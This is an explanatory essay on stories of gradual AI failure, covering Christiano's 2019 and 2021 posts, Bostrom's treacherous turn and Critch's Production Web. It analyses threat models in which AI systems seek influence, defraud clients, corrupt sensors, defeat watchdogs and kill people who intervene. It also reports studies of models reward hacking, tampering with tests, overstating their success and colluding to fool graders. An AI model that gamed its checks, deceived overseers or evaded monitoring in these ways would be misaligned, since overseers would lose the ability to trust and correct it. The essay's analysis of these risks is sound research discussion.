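# Stories of gradual AI failure: the charge of vagueness and the attempts to make them concrete

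## The gradual failure story of 2019 and what a concrete version would need

Stories of gradual AI failure describe how humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence without any sudden seizure of power. In these stories, people hand decisions to AI systems a few at a time, in companies, police forces, legislatures and armies, because each handover brings some benefit. Eventually they can no longer steer the resulting society, and nobody can say exactly when they lost control. The best-known account is *What failure looks like*, a short essay that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Several researchers welcomed it as a more believable picture of AI catastrophe than the ones they had encountered earlier, though some of them also complained that it was vague.

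### The story Christiano was arguing against

Christiano opens with the picture he rejects, in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a much fuller version in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His story begins years before the disaster, when driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and the public reasonably concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group builds a general machine intelligence. It behaves well in a closed test environment, and better still as it grows more capable, so the researchers let it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, then turns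 on its makers without warning once it is strong enough to win.

The AI doesn't need to have plotted from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, divides his scenario into four phases. Researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. Its self-improvement then escapes their control. Next, the AI prepares in secret while pretending to be nice. Finally, it acts in the open, perhaps killing the humans first to remove opposition. Accounts like this, in which one or more AI systems act against humans to seize control, are takeover stories. Bostrom's version relies on what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over all rivals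 so large that its holder can dictate terms.

Christiano never much believed in that lead. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), he recalled doubting it while Bostrom was still writing the book. He also found it strange that the book gave only one chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which many actors are powerful and none dominates, because he thought the great majority of possible outcomes were of that sort. He granted that the book's arguments are milder than the impression it leaves, and Filan added that Bostrom had warned readers not to judge a topic's probability by the space it gets. In the 2019 post, Christiano is responding to the popular impression, which he himself goes on to call a caricature.

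Christiano's own picture has no single villain. Machines do nearly all the important thinking, and he told Filan that if their aims differ from ours, it is as if every human had ten bad employees. The post assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy before things go wrong. He wrote that if progress were too fast for AI to spread that widely, he would expect something closer to the caricature, with much the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

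### Part I: getting what you measure

Both parts of the post describe what happens if people fail at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want. ("Trying" is shorthand. Christiano told Filan that he expects neural networks to be fragmented things without tidy beliefs and desires.)

Part I starts from a limit on trial and error. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a thousand messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because the helper has no quick way to measure success. Machine learning searches enormous numbers of strategies for ones that score well, so it helps people far more with the first kind of task than with the second. They end up optimising a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

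Reported crime falls when criminals commit fewer crimes, but also when victims stop complaining. A system that learns to reduce reported crime will find both ways to do it. In Christiano's story, the police eventually get their results by creating a false sense of security, hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

Wealth on paper likewise gives investors little real influence. They own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to change something in the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing that it worked. Christiano returned to this image in 2021, describing to Filan a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens. The rich person cannot learn what is going on or whom to hold accountable. Christiano called this his default picture of failure, in which the world "will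 gradually drift off the rails".

For a while people notice such problems and patch them with better proxies and ad hoc rules. But the patching becomes too complicated for unaided humans, so they hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error and again optimise for a measurable goal. Eventually the combined effect of the optimising systems works against any large repair. Some states may slow AI down sharply, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile most people are getting richer, and educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". In his account humans survive, but their values become one of many influences on the future.

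No system in Part I has to hide what it is after. Each one pursues the score that people gave it.

### Part II: influence-seekers

Part II concerns what training can produce by accident. Training tests and adjusts huge numbers of policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps those that perform well. A policy that aims to gain influence and understands its situation would also perform well, because good performance is how a system gets trusted with more. Its score would therefore not distinguish it from a system whose actual goal is to do the task.

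Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

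Influence-seeking systems are also hard to remove. If people give more power to the systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. Human inspectors can catch influence-seekers only while humans can still outthink them. After that, machines must do the inspecting, and they are subject to the same selection pressure.

At first the influence-seekers are useful. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company steals money. Such a failure can serve as a warning shot, a limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger. Christiano worried that people might fix the small failures so well that no medium-sized one ever happened. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail. Their failures deepen the shock and push other systems into conditions unlike anything in their training. By this stage society could not recover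 if many systems failed together, so the influence-seekers have more to gain from the aftermath than from good behaviour. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", but he also allowed for a quieter version in which military leaders give an order that has no effect, then find that their response to the problem has no effect either.

### Why the two parts need separate treatment

Part II shares much with the takeover story, so only Part I is a gradual failure story from beginning to end. Zack M. Davis, commenting under Christiano's post, called Part II the classic treacherous turn, carried out piecemeal by different systems across society. Daniel Kokotajlo matched its stages to Bostrom's, pairing the influence gained by gaming tests with covert preparation, and the later change of incentives with the turn.

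Readers often blur the two parts. In the comments, Christiano agreed that a Vox article had misread "influence" in Part II as a talent for persuading people, when his central examples included control of the military. He thought the article was more accurate about Part I. Christiano is partly responsible for the blurring, because he concedes in the post that there is no clear line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy, and he later described catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking.

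Confusing the two parts matters because an objection to one may not apply to the other. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo reread the post and found it "all very vague", he quoted the cascade of failures in Part II, whereas Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found Part I more nebulous.

The terms "outer" and "inner" alignment failure help to keep them apart. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew this distinction three months after the post. In an outer alignment failure, the objective that programmers train the system on rewards something other than what people want. For example, a police system might earn its reward for low reported crime. In an inner alignment failure, the trained system pursues a goal different from the one its training objective rewards. The paper illustrates this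 with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn "go to doors" or "go to red things", and both goals score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects painted red, an agent that learned the second goal would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

Part I is mostly a story of outer failure, and Part II is mostly a story of inner failure. Christiano worked out the outer case at more length in another story in 2021. The two labels fit the parts only loosely. Christiano told Filan that in general nobody can look at a system and sort its problems into outer and inner ones. He uses the terms mainly for a two-step research plan, in which developers first find a good objective and then get the system to adopt it.

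### What the word "vague" can mean

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, nominated the post for a LessWrong review of writing from 2019. He agreed with other commenters that it was "light on concrete details", but still found its abstract stories much more compelling as descriptions of the future than the usual ones, which he thought mostly show a world that ignores the problem.

At least three different faults go by the name of vagueness, and they call for different remedies.

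The simplest kind of vagueness is missing detail, where the author leaves out a step that the argument needs. For example, Christiano writes that large attempts at repair will eventually meet opposition from "millions of optimizers", but he doesn't explain how a police system and a stock-trading system, which maximise unrelated scores, would come to work towards the same end. If nobody can supply the missing step, the argument doesn't support its conclusion.

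Christiano kept the post abstract on purpose and defended that choice. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, had listed scenarios that the post left out, including AI-driven propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane and a national economy that merges into a single AI. Christiano replied that some of these were separate problems, while others would make matters worse without changing "the broad outline". He wanted to show what failure looks like under something close to business as usual. Sceptics who doubt that AI will improve overnight, that nations will go to war over it, or that no one will be paying attention would then have to say whether any risk remains without those things. In the same comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the post was not a forecast of failure.

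Probability also gives Christiano a reason to leave out details, since each one is another thing that has to come true. A story with five independent details, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, has only about a 17 percent chance of being right as a whole. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Dai thought a vivid story about one risk could also leave readers believing it was the only one. This defence justifies not naming the company or the year, but it doesn't justify a gap in the mechanism, because the broad outline depends on the mechanism too.

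The most serious of the three is that the story is compatible with any observation. In Part I, falling reported crime, surveys that find people content and a growing economy could indicate either success or failure, since the systems are optimising those figures. Part II fits repeated small failures in automated systems, but also a long run without failures, if people have been fixing the small ones. Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether the post described a future catastrophe or current events. Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and that advanced AI might make this better or worse. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with today's "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" methods, not a necessary feature of AI. Christiano's reply explains where the danger would come from,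 but not what Baumann should expect to see if Christiano is wrong.

Takeover stories are open to the same charge. A safe AI and a treacherous one would both behave well in Bostrom's test environment, so good behaviour there does not distinguish them. Naming the city, the police chief and the software vendor would not make a story easier to test. It would help to specify which measures should diverge, roughly when, and what pattern would count against the story.

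### Five questions

A concrete story of gradual failure has to answer five questions about mechanisms and expectations. An author can answer them without inventing characters or pretending to know exactly what will happen.

1. What goes wrong in training? An answer identifies what the training rewards, what the system learns from it, and why better feedback fails to correct the result.
2. Why does deployment continue? In Part I plenty of people sense that something is off. The story needs a reason why they go on handing over control, or why their objections change nothing.
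3. Why can't people undo it? Societies have backed out of bad policies before. A permanent loss of control requires lock-in, a state of affairs that even people who want to reverse it can no longer reverse.
4. What happens to people? They might live in comfort without power, or in misery, or die out, and these are very different outcomes to warn someone about.
5. When would it happen, and with what early signs? This is the question that bears on testing. It calls for a rough date or at least an order of events, and for observations that would make the story less likely.

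*What failure looks like* contains material for answering each of the first four questions. On the fifth, it includes some remarks about warning shots but no dates.

These questions are harder to answer for a gradual story than for Bostrom's. His treacherous turn answers several of them at once: people release the AI because it passed every test, they can't reverse the decision because the AI is now stronger than they are, and they see no warning because it hides its intentions. Part I has no such event, so it has to explain separately why people carry on, why they can't turn back, and why they don't see the failure coming. Each explanation has to hold for years, in a society full of people who could still object.

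## What the AI systems are trained to do and how it goes wrong

Christiano filled in the training step two years later, in April 2021, when he posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In a few pages, it follows one economy from its first automated factories to the point where people have lost control of it. He had written it some months earlier and posted it after Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published a similar story about a "production web" of automated companies. In Christiano's story, people train AI systems to produce results that people will approve of in hindsight, and the systems learn to do so. Nothing in the training makes them aim for results that are actually good, but for a long time the difference isn't visible.

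### Judging by results

The story begins during a boom in which machine learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other systems design the factories and the robots inside them, and financial systems allocate money to companies using forecasts and audits also produced by AI. Defence contractors use AI to design drones. Everyone expects automated systems to manage those drones in battle, because a fight between two fleets would be too fast for people to follow. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up, and they want a share.

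At this stage people still roughly understand what is going on. An engineer who understands factories can look at a proposed design and give the system a high score if the design is good. Then the designs become so complicated that no engineer can say what the robots are doing or why one robot is better than another. After that, people can reward only the final results, such as Amazon paying its shareholders, widgets selling, the numbers in people's accounts going up, and American cities staying safe in elaborate war games.

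Judging by results rewards whatever produces the appearance of a result, though it is a reasonable method and the one most people use to judge a pension fund. The first frauds soon follow. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors out of later investors' deposits, and the client finds out when trying to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy can corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything there still looks fine.

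The systems are doing what they were trained to do. In the comments under the story, Christiano stressed that the financial adviser and the factory system understand that their customers will be unhappy a few months later. They go ahead anyway because their training covered the account balance and the quarterly report, but not what the customer would think the following year.

### Repairs that work

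People fix these problems easily. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser now gets a large negative reward. When someone corrects an audit, the corrected figures go into the training data, along with a penalty. The army checks on its cities by satellite as well as by radio. The systems learn that a good early report is worth little if anything looks suspicious a year later. People then audit the auditors, watch the auditors' offices on camera, and point a hundred other cameras at anything that somebody might tamper with.

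Later in 2021 Christiano gave Filan a plainer version, about an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. The boss reviews the work every week. One week the employee fakes some numbers, and the boss notices a week later. So the boss starts rewarding only work that still looks good after a month, and the faking stops. The employee does plenty of useful work throughout. The longer review period fixes every problem the boss has seen so far, but the employee still cares only about getting good reviews.

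Filan asked why anyone would do something as "transparently silly" as applying a fix that predictably leaves the worst danger in place. Christiano didn't think it would look silly at the time. If a system works towards a review five years away and has never done anything bad, whether it could do something terrible that would stay hidden for five years is a hard empirical question. Any failure that remains after all the fixes must be of a kind nobody has seen before, and Christiano doubted that societies are good at worrying about such failures.

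The factory and its auditors can serve as an illustration of what the repairs leave behind. The numbers here are invented and are not Christiano's. Suppose honest output earns the factory's AI system a reward of 100. Collusion earns 150 if nobody detects it and costs 200 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected reward for collusion is

150(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 150 − 350*p*.

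This is more than 100 when *p* is below 50/350, or 1/7. Training will therefore favour collusion if people catch it less than about 14 percent of the time.

Now suppose the system can find four ways to inflate its report. Each earns 150 if it works, but some are harder to detect than others.

| Trick | Chance of detection | Expected reward, penalty of 200 | Expected reward, penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
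| Fake invoices | 60% | −60 | −540 |
| Counting next year's orders | 20% | 80 | −80 |
| A deal with the auditor | 5% | 132.5 | 92.5 |
| Altered meters | 1% | 146.5 | 138.5 |

With a penalty of 200, fake invoices and early orders earn less than honest work, so training discourages them, but a deal with the auditor earns more. The owners eventually discover such a deal and raise the penalty to 1,000, which lowers the break-even chance of detection to about 4 percent. Deals with the auditor then also earn less than honest work, but altering the meters still earns far more. No penalty can deter a trick that nobody can ever detect. Better auditing has a similar effect to a higher penalty, because it raises the chance of detecting tricks that auditors already understand.

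The owners would also misjudge how well they were doing. If a hundred factories make deals with their auditors, inspectors will catch about five. If all hundred then switch to altering their meters, inspectors will catch about one, so detected fraud will fall by 80 percent even though just as many factories are cheating.

Patching can still work under this arithmetic if people can push the chance of detection above the break-even point for every trick a system can find. Honest work is then the better strategy, and there is no disaster. The outcome depends on whether people learn to detect tricks as fast as systems find new ones. In Christiano's story people fall behind, because the world they are trying to inspect keeps getting faster and stranger.

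### Safety that nobody understands

The automated factories end up mostly making parts for other automated factories. Academics turn to studying the machines that AI has designed. Chief executives can still sound as if they understand their companies, because AI assistants write their talking points.

The drone episode shows the repairs continuing to work well. In Christiano's story, a drone can at some point do serious harm without anyone being able to trace it to a legal person. A city with poor defences could then expect drones to come and steal, kidnap and extort. Things never get quite that bad, because people see the danger coming and try very hard to prevent it with more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and rules that make attacks traceable. Whoever is behind a harmful drone has to pay for the damage, so in effect the harm becomes part of the reward function of every AI system in the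 world.

Unusually for a disaster story, regulation succeeds. People don't understand how the new rules work or what the treaties between states do, but they can tell that they are safe and that nobody is dying. They are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have.

Some people are still frightened, so they train watchdogs, which are AI systems that look for trouble and explain it. At first a watchdog can show people why a particular change is dangerous, and they act on the warning. Later they can no longer tell a true warning from a false one, because a system trained to find alarming things will always find some. To investigate, they can use AI auditors that report no problem, or more sceptical ones that always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way that people would understand. Taking a factory apart doesn't help. The investigators find vast numbers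 of robots and components, follow a part along the supply chain, and still can't tell what it is for. They can't tell whether the factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system.

The watchdogs fail for the same reason the financial adviser did. Their reward depends on how people judge their warnings, and once people can't check the warnings, an honest one gets no more reward than a dishonest one.

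### The seizure of the sensors

By now the systems would forecast and avoid almost any disaster that would show up on camera, so the remaining risk is of disasters that no camera records. In the last part of the story, AI systems plant security flaws in the sensors, disrupt communications, and physically destroy some sensors, moving too fast for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and every system ends up with a perfect score.

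In the factory illustration, this would be a trick that permanently reduces the chance of detection to zero. No penalty would follow in either of the cases Christiano described to Filan: people might never learn what had happened, or they might learn it but "no longer control the levers of the performance review".

The ending also gives a reason, missing from the 2019 post, why systems with unrelated scores would resist repair together. A police system and a stock-trading system both get their scores from records of events in the world. If someone permanently falsifies all the records, both systems get full marks. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments whether the AIs were all on the same team, and Christiano said no. He imagines them fighting all the time in ordinary ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. But he thinks they will tend to bring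 about an outcome in which humans are deluded, because it benefits many of them at once. He had no strong view on whether this would require explicit coordination.

When Critch asked which of the machines were misaligned, Christiano replied that all of them were. He was ruling out a story in which well-intentioned systems produce a bad result by interacting in unexpected ways. Each machine searches for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, and it can easily work out that its owners would object to what it is doing. The systems that build the sensor network put flaws in it that nobody asked for. An aligned watchdog would explain to people how someone might corrupt the sensors and how to prevent it.

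### What Christiano himself thought unlikely

Christiano says in the story's first lines that it has a harder alignment problem, a more competent response to AI from society, and a worse outcome than he expects, so it is not a forecast. He puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He gives no figure for the combination, and multiplying the percentiles wouldn't produce one, because a harder alignment problem also makes a bad outcome more likely. He also thought the pace was a bit fast, since the story is at the short end of his range of 3 to 30 years.

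Christiano's most important caveat is that a system that scores well in training could have picked up any of several aims. In this story the systems all generalise "correctly", by which he means that in new situations they keep trying to make things look good to human judges equipped with all those sensors and audits. He describes two alternatives. A system might aim for a low loss (the number that measures its error in training) and come to treat the data that reaches one particular copy of itself as the only thing that matters. It would then only have to seize the hardware it runs on. Or a system might have some unrelated goal and do well in training to gain power for later, like the influence-seekers of the 2019 post. That system would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled, and wouldn't need to fool any sensors.

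Failure would usually come earlier in those versions. Christiano thinks that technical researchers would have more ways to avoid it, but that building more sensors would help much less. In the comments he called the "correct" case "somewhat improbable" and one of the least realistic parts of the story. He chose it to focus on outer alignment and to keep the story simple.

This is a reasonable way to argue. If people lose control even when the systems learn exactly the aim that training rewards, then getting systems to learn that aim is not enough to keep people safe. But it means the most detailed account of how training goes wrong depends on an assumption that its author doubts.

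### Objections from the comments

One commenter asked why no inspector AI earns an enormous reward by exposing the plan, since seizing the world's cameras without a mistake must take a lot of preparation. Christiano agreed that this would work if the inspector could explain the danger in terms people understood. But then rivalry between AIs would be unnecessary, because people would already have trained systems to explain such risks to them. So the plan has to be one that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every problem with it. He suggested tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, interactions between computer systems that are impractical to simulate, and new AI systems designed by AIs, which people can judge only from predictions of how they will behave.

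That condition is hard to meet, because an inspector could point to a flaw in one camera for people to test, without explaining the entire plan. The plan would survive only if every piece that people could test looked innocent or resembled the ordinary faults that turn up in any large network. Christiano granted that people would have many tools for getting round the problem, and he named this as one of the big ways in which the story is more pessimistic than his default view. He does expect events to become incomprehensible eventually, but he thinks it more likely that AI systems would first have had time to solve alignment or to help people reach some safer political arrangement.

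Wei Dai wondered why researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment itself, for example through debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers and a human judges. Christiano replied that they do use such methods, or better ones developed by then, but it wasn't clear to him that any of these would change the main dynamic. Dai thought that the post should then say what happened when the researchers tried. It doesn't, so readers can't tell why debate fails or at what point, and this is the largest gap in the mechanism. Christiano wrote that there is a reasonable chance that alignment "just isn't very tractable", and that the story takes place in a world where that is so.

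Dai also asked what stops people from going collectively insane under a barrage of AI propaganda. Christiano answered that people's own AI systems would screen their messages, and that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. This is consistent with the story's inspectors ending up protecting nobody. The systems protect people from any harm that people would later notice and resent, and the protection ends only when people can no longer notice anything.

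Kokotajlo thought the least plausible part of the story was how competent society is. He also expected some groups to build much cruder AI systems than those in the story, for instance by making an AI curious and hoping for the best. Christiano largely agreed. He had already written in the post that he doubted society would be so competent and unified, and had sketched an alternative in which people yell at each other, AI commits widespread fraud, and civilisation collapses. He assumed that crude systems also existed in his story and added a little to the competitive pressure. Assuming a competent society lets the story show how people could lose without being careless, since they patch every fraud they find.

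Christiano gave a weaker answer to Kokotajlo's other question, why the war games never turn into a war. Kokotajlo pointed out that wars have been frequent in history and that fast technological change makes gambling tempting. Christiano said that he had mostly extended the recent trend. He added that a war might come before the story gets going, and that the fast part of the story would feel shorter than the seventy years that had passed without a major war. When Kokotajlo suggested that those seventy years might have been largely luck, Christiano was willing to accept luck as an explanation. The weakness of this answer matters little here, because a war could cut the story short or change it into a different one but wouldn't fix the problems with how the AI systems are trained.

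### A step that nobody can describe

The question about inspectors exposes a limit that Christiano couldn't have removed by writing a longer story. If he could explain how the AI systems seize the sensors in enough detail for readers to see that the plan would work and was bad, an inspector in the story could explain it too, and people would stop it. The decisive step therefore has to be beyond human understanding, including Christiano's. As a result, the story is least specific where a sceptic would most want detail. It describes a victim of the Ponzi scheme trying to get the money out, but for the seizure of the sensors it only lists things that happen to sensors, cables and data centres.

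A beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to name a winning move, and a defender of the story could fairly make this comparison. But the beginner's confidence comes from the thousands of games that grandmasters have won, and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems defeating a worldwide network of sensors and auditors. Any evidence has to come from smaller contests, in which people write a scoring rule, AI models search for ways around it, and people patch the rule. AI companies now run such contests all the time to train their models.

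### Models that game their graders

Since about 2024, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning and programming. A model attempts a task, an automated grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In programming, the grader usually runs a set of tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task its developers intended.

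The early frauds in Christiano's story now have close counterparts. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of o3, then a new OpenAI model. When METR asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and prevented the system from measuring the real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the task description mentioned scientists who would rely on the result.

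Like the financial adviser with the Ponzi scheme, o3 could tell that its user would object and went ahead anyway. But its cheating was much cruder than anything in the story. METR found cheating in only 0.7 percent of an earlier version's runs on one large set of tasks, although on one task the model eventually cheated in every run. METR considered the cheating fairly harmless and easy to spot because the model openly described what it was doing.

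Some mismatches between reward and intention involve no planning by the AI. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those answers to train new models. This case resembles the proxies in the 2019 post more than the 2021 story, in which the systems anticipate what people will find out.

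The best evidence on patching comes from the Qwen Team, which develops AI models at the Chinese company Alibaba. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team examined a model's attempts at programming tasks in an environment from which it had already removed several known leaks. Attempts that involved tampering with the tests or the scoring software succeeded less often than average. In about 4 percent of attempts the model tracked down a copy of the solution, and those succeeded 72 percent of the time, against 60 percent for all attempts. The known tricks had stopped paying and a rarer one still paid, much as in the factory table. (The tricks may also turn up more often on certain kinds of task, so the comparison is a loose one.)

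The team then added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps. An AI reviewer kept looking for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed using a flagged trick fell from 28.57 percent to 0.56 percent, while the share that it passed without one rose from 40 to 61 percent. This improvement shows that the middle of Christiano's story, where the fixes work, is realistic. However, both figures depend on what the monitor can detect, so a pass that used a trick it missed would count as clean. The team concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the checks, as Christiano's characters do successfully for years.

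METR warned that penalising detected cheating will also reward undetected cheating. It preferred to close the loophole in the scoring code rather than punish the model. In the factory illustration, that would mean making the meters impossible to alter instead of raising the fine. But closing a loophole doesn't remove a model's habit of looking for one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models difficult tasks in an environment with no leaked answers. Nearly every model looked for leaked answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. The finding supports Christiano's claim that people can block a bad action without changing the tendency behind it, but it doesn't show that the tendency amounts to a long-term aim.

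His assumption about "correct" generalisation is harder to test. A model that aims for its grader's approval will behave the same as one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of o3 from different points in its training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies further on thousands of fictional documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming job that forced a choice between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

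The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model's behaviour came to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. Across 14 other programming evaluations, which used harmless choices of coding style, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow, while the balance of influence among other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

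These results make the "somewhat improbable" assumption more plausible than it seemed in 2021, but they don't establish it. A model that wanted its grader's approval only as a means to some other goal would have behaved the same way, and Højmark and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. This is the difference between Christiano's main story and its treacherous variant. The versions they tested had no safety training, and the work covered only programming and honesty tasks. An automated grader scoring a piece of code is also very different from people judging events a year later with a hundred cameras to help them.

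There is also some evidence of collusion. Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated in July 2026 to fool an automated scorer and hide their cheating, though they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. This makes the factory's deal with its auditors easier to believe, but it lends less support to the final seizure, in which the systems have to defeat every check that people have.

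Rogero finds that cheating has become more sophisticated as models have improved, and that it also occurs in real users' coding sessions, where models overstate their success or weaken the checks on their work. But studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. The factory illustration suggests one reason to be careful with counts of cheating, since a system that had moved on to better tricks would show up in them less. A low count can't serve as evidence for the story either.

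This evidence bears on the first half of Christiano's story. The studies show models that knowingly game a score, fixes that work on known tricks, and models' growing sensitivity to what the grader rewards. They don't show anything like a plan that stays hidden for years, or a cheat that people couldn't understand once they had found it. Researchers would have trouble reporting a cheat they couldn't understand, because they have to recognise a cheat before they can count it. METR still manually checks the runs that its detection methods flag. The check is quick when the model has described its strategy, but in other cases the reviewer has to know the task well and read the code closely. METR expects that it might one day lose confidence in these reviews.

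## Why people and institutions keep handing over control

A story of gradual AI failure has to explain why worried people, including directors and ministers with real authority, keep handing over control for years. In Christiano's 2021 story, people keep using AI systems that game their rewards because every fix seems to work.

Andrew Critch argues that competition leads people and institutions to keep handing over control. In 2020 he urged safety researchers to study interactions among many AI systems and many groups of people, but by his own account "without concrete extinction scenarios". He supplied several in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

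### The Production Web

Critch's main story starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge begin to fall behind, so they have to automate too.

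The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals, and they start trading mainly with one another. At first they work in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers then join, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. The "production web" can now supply everything it needs without outside companies. One member develops an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

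By this time human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, which destroys the paper trail. Regulators want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but they learn very little from auditing ordinary money. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can build a good legal case either, because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, under which the main test is whether a company harms its customers, for example by raising prices. These companies sell people large amounts of goods for almost nothing.

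Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

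This account is much more specific than the 2019 post about why people hand over control. The manager gets an easier job and later a pension, the customer gets cheap goods, and the regulator can't identify a consumer who has been harmed. A director who objects can slow down only one company.

### Changing the cast

Critch then retells the story twice, with different details but the same ending. In version 1b, coding assistants replace the engineers first, and the management software comes later. In version 1c, some banks keep the companies' business by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries offer looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules or fall behind. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find they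 would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch calls a process of this kind a robust agent-agnostic process, and illustrates it with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front leads, and the leader can change several times during the walk. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI, in which case correcting or shutting down a single system or company would not be enough.

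In the Production Web story, competitive pressure to produce drives the handover of control. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop in which any part of the economy that produces more slowly than it could loses ground to a faster part. The loop works the same way whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

This gives Critch a better defence of abstraction than Christiano's, which rested on probability. Critch argues that some details make no difference to the outcome. If the group will reach the restaurant whoever leads, naming the leader does not improve the forecast of where they will eat.

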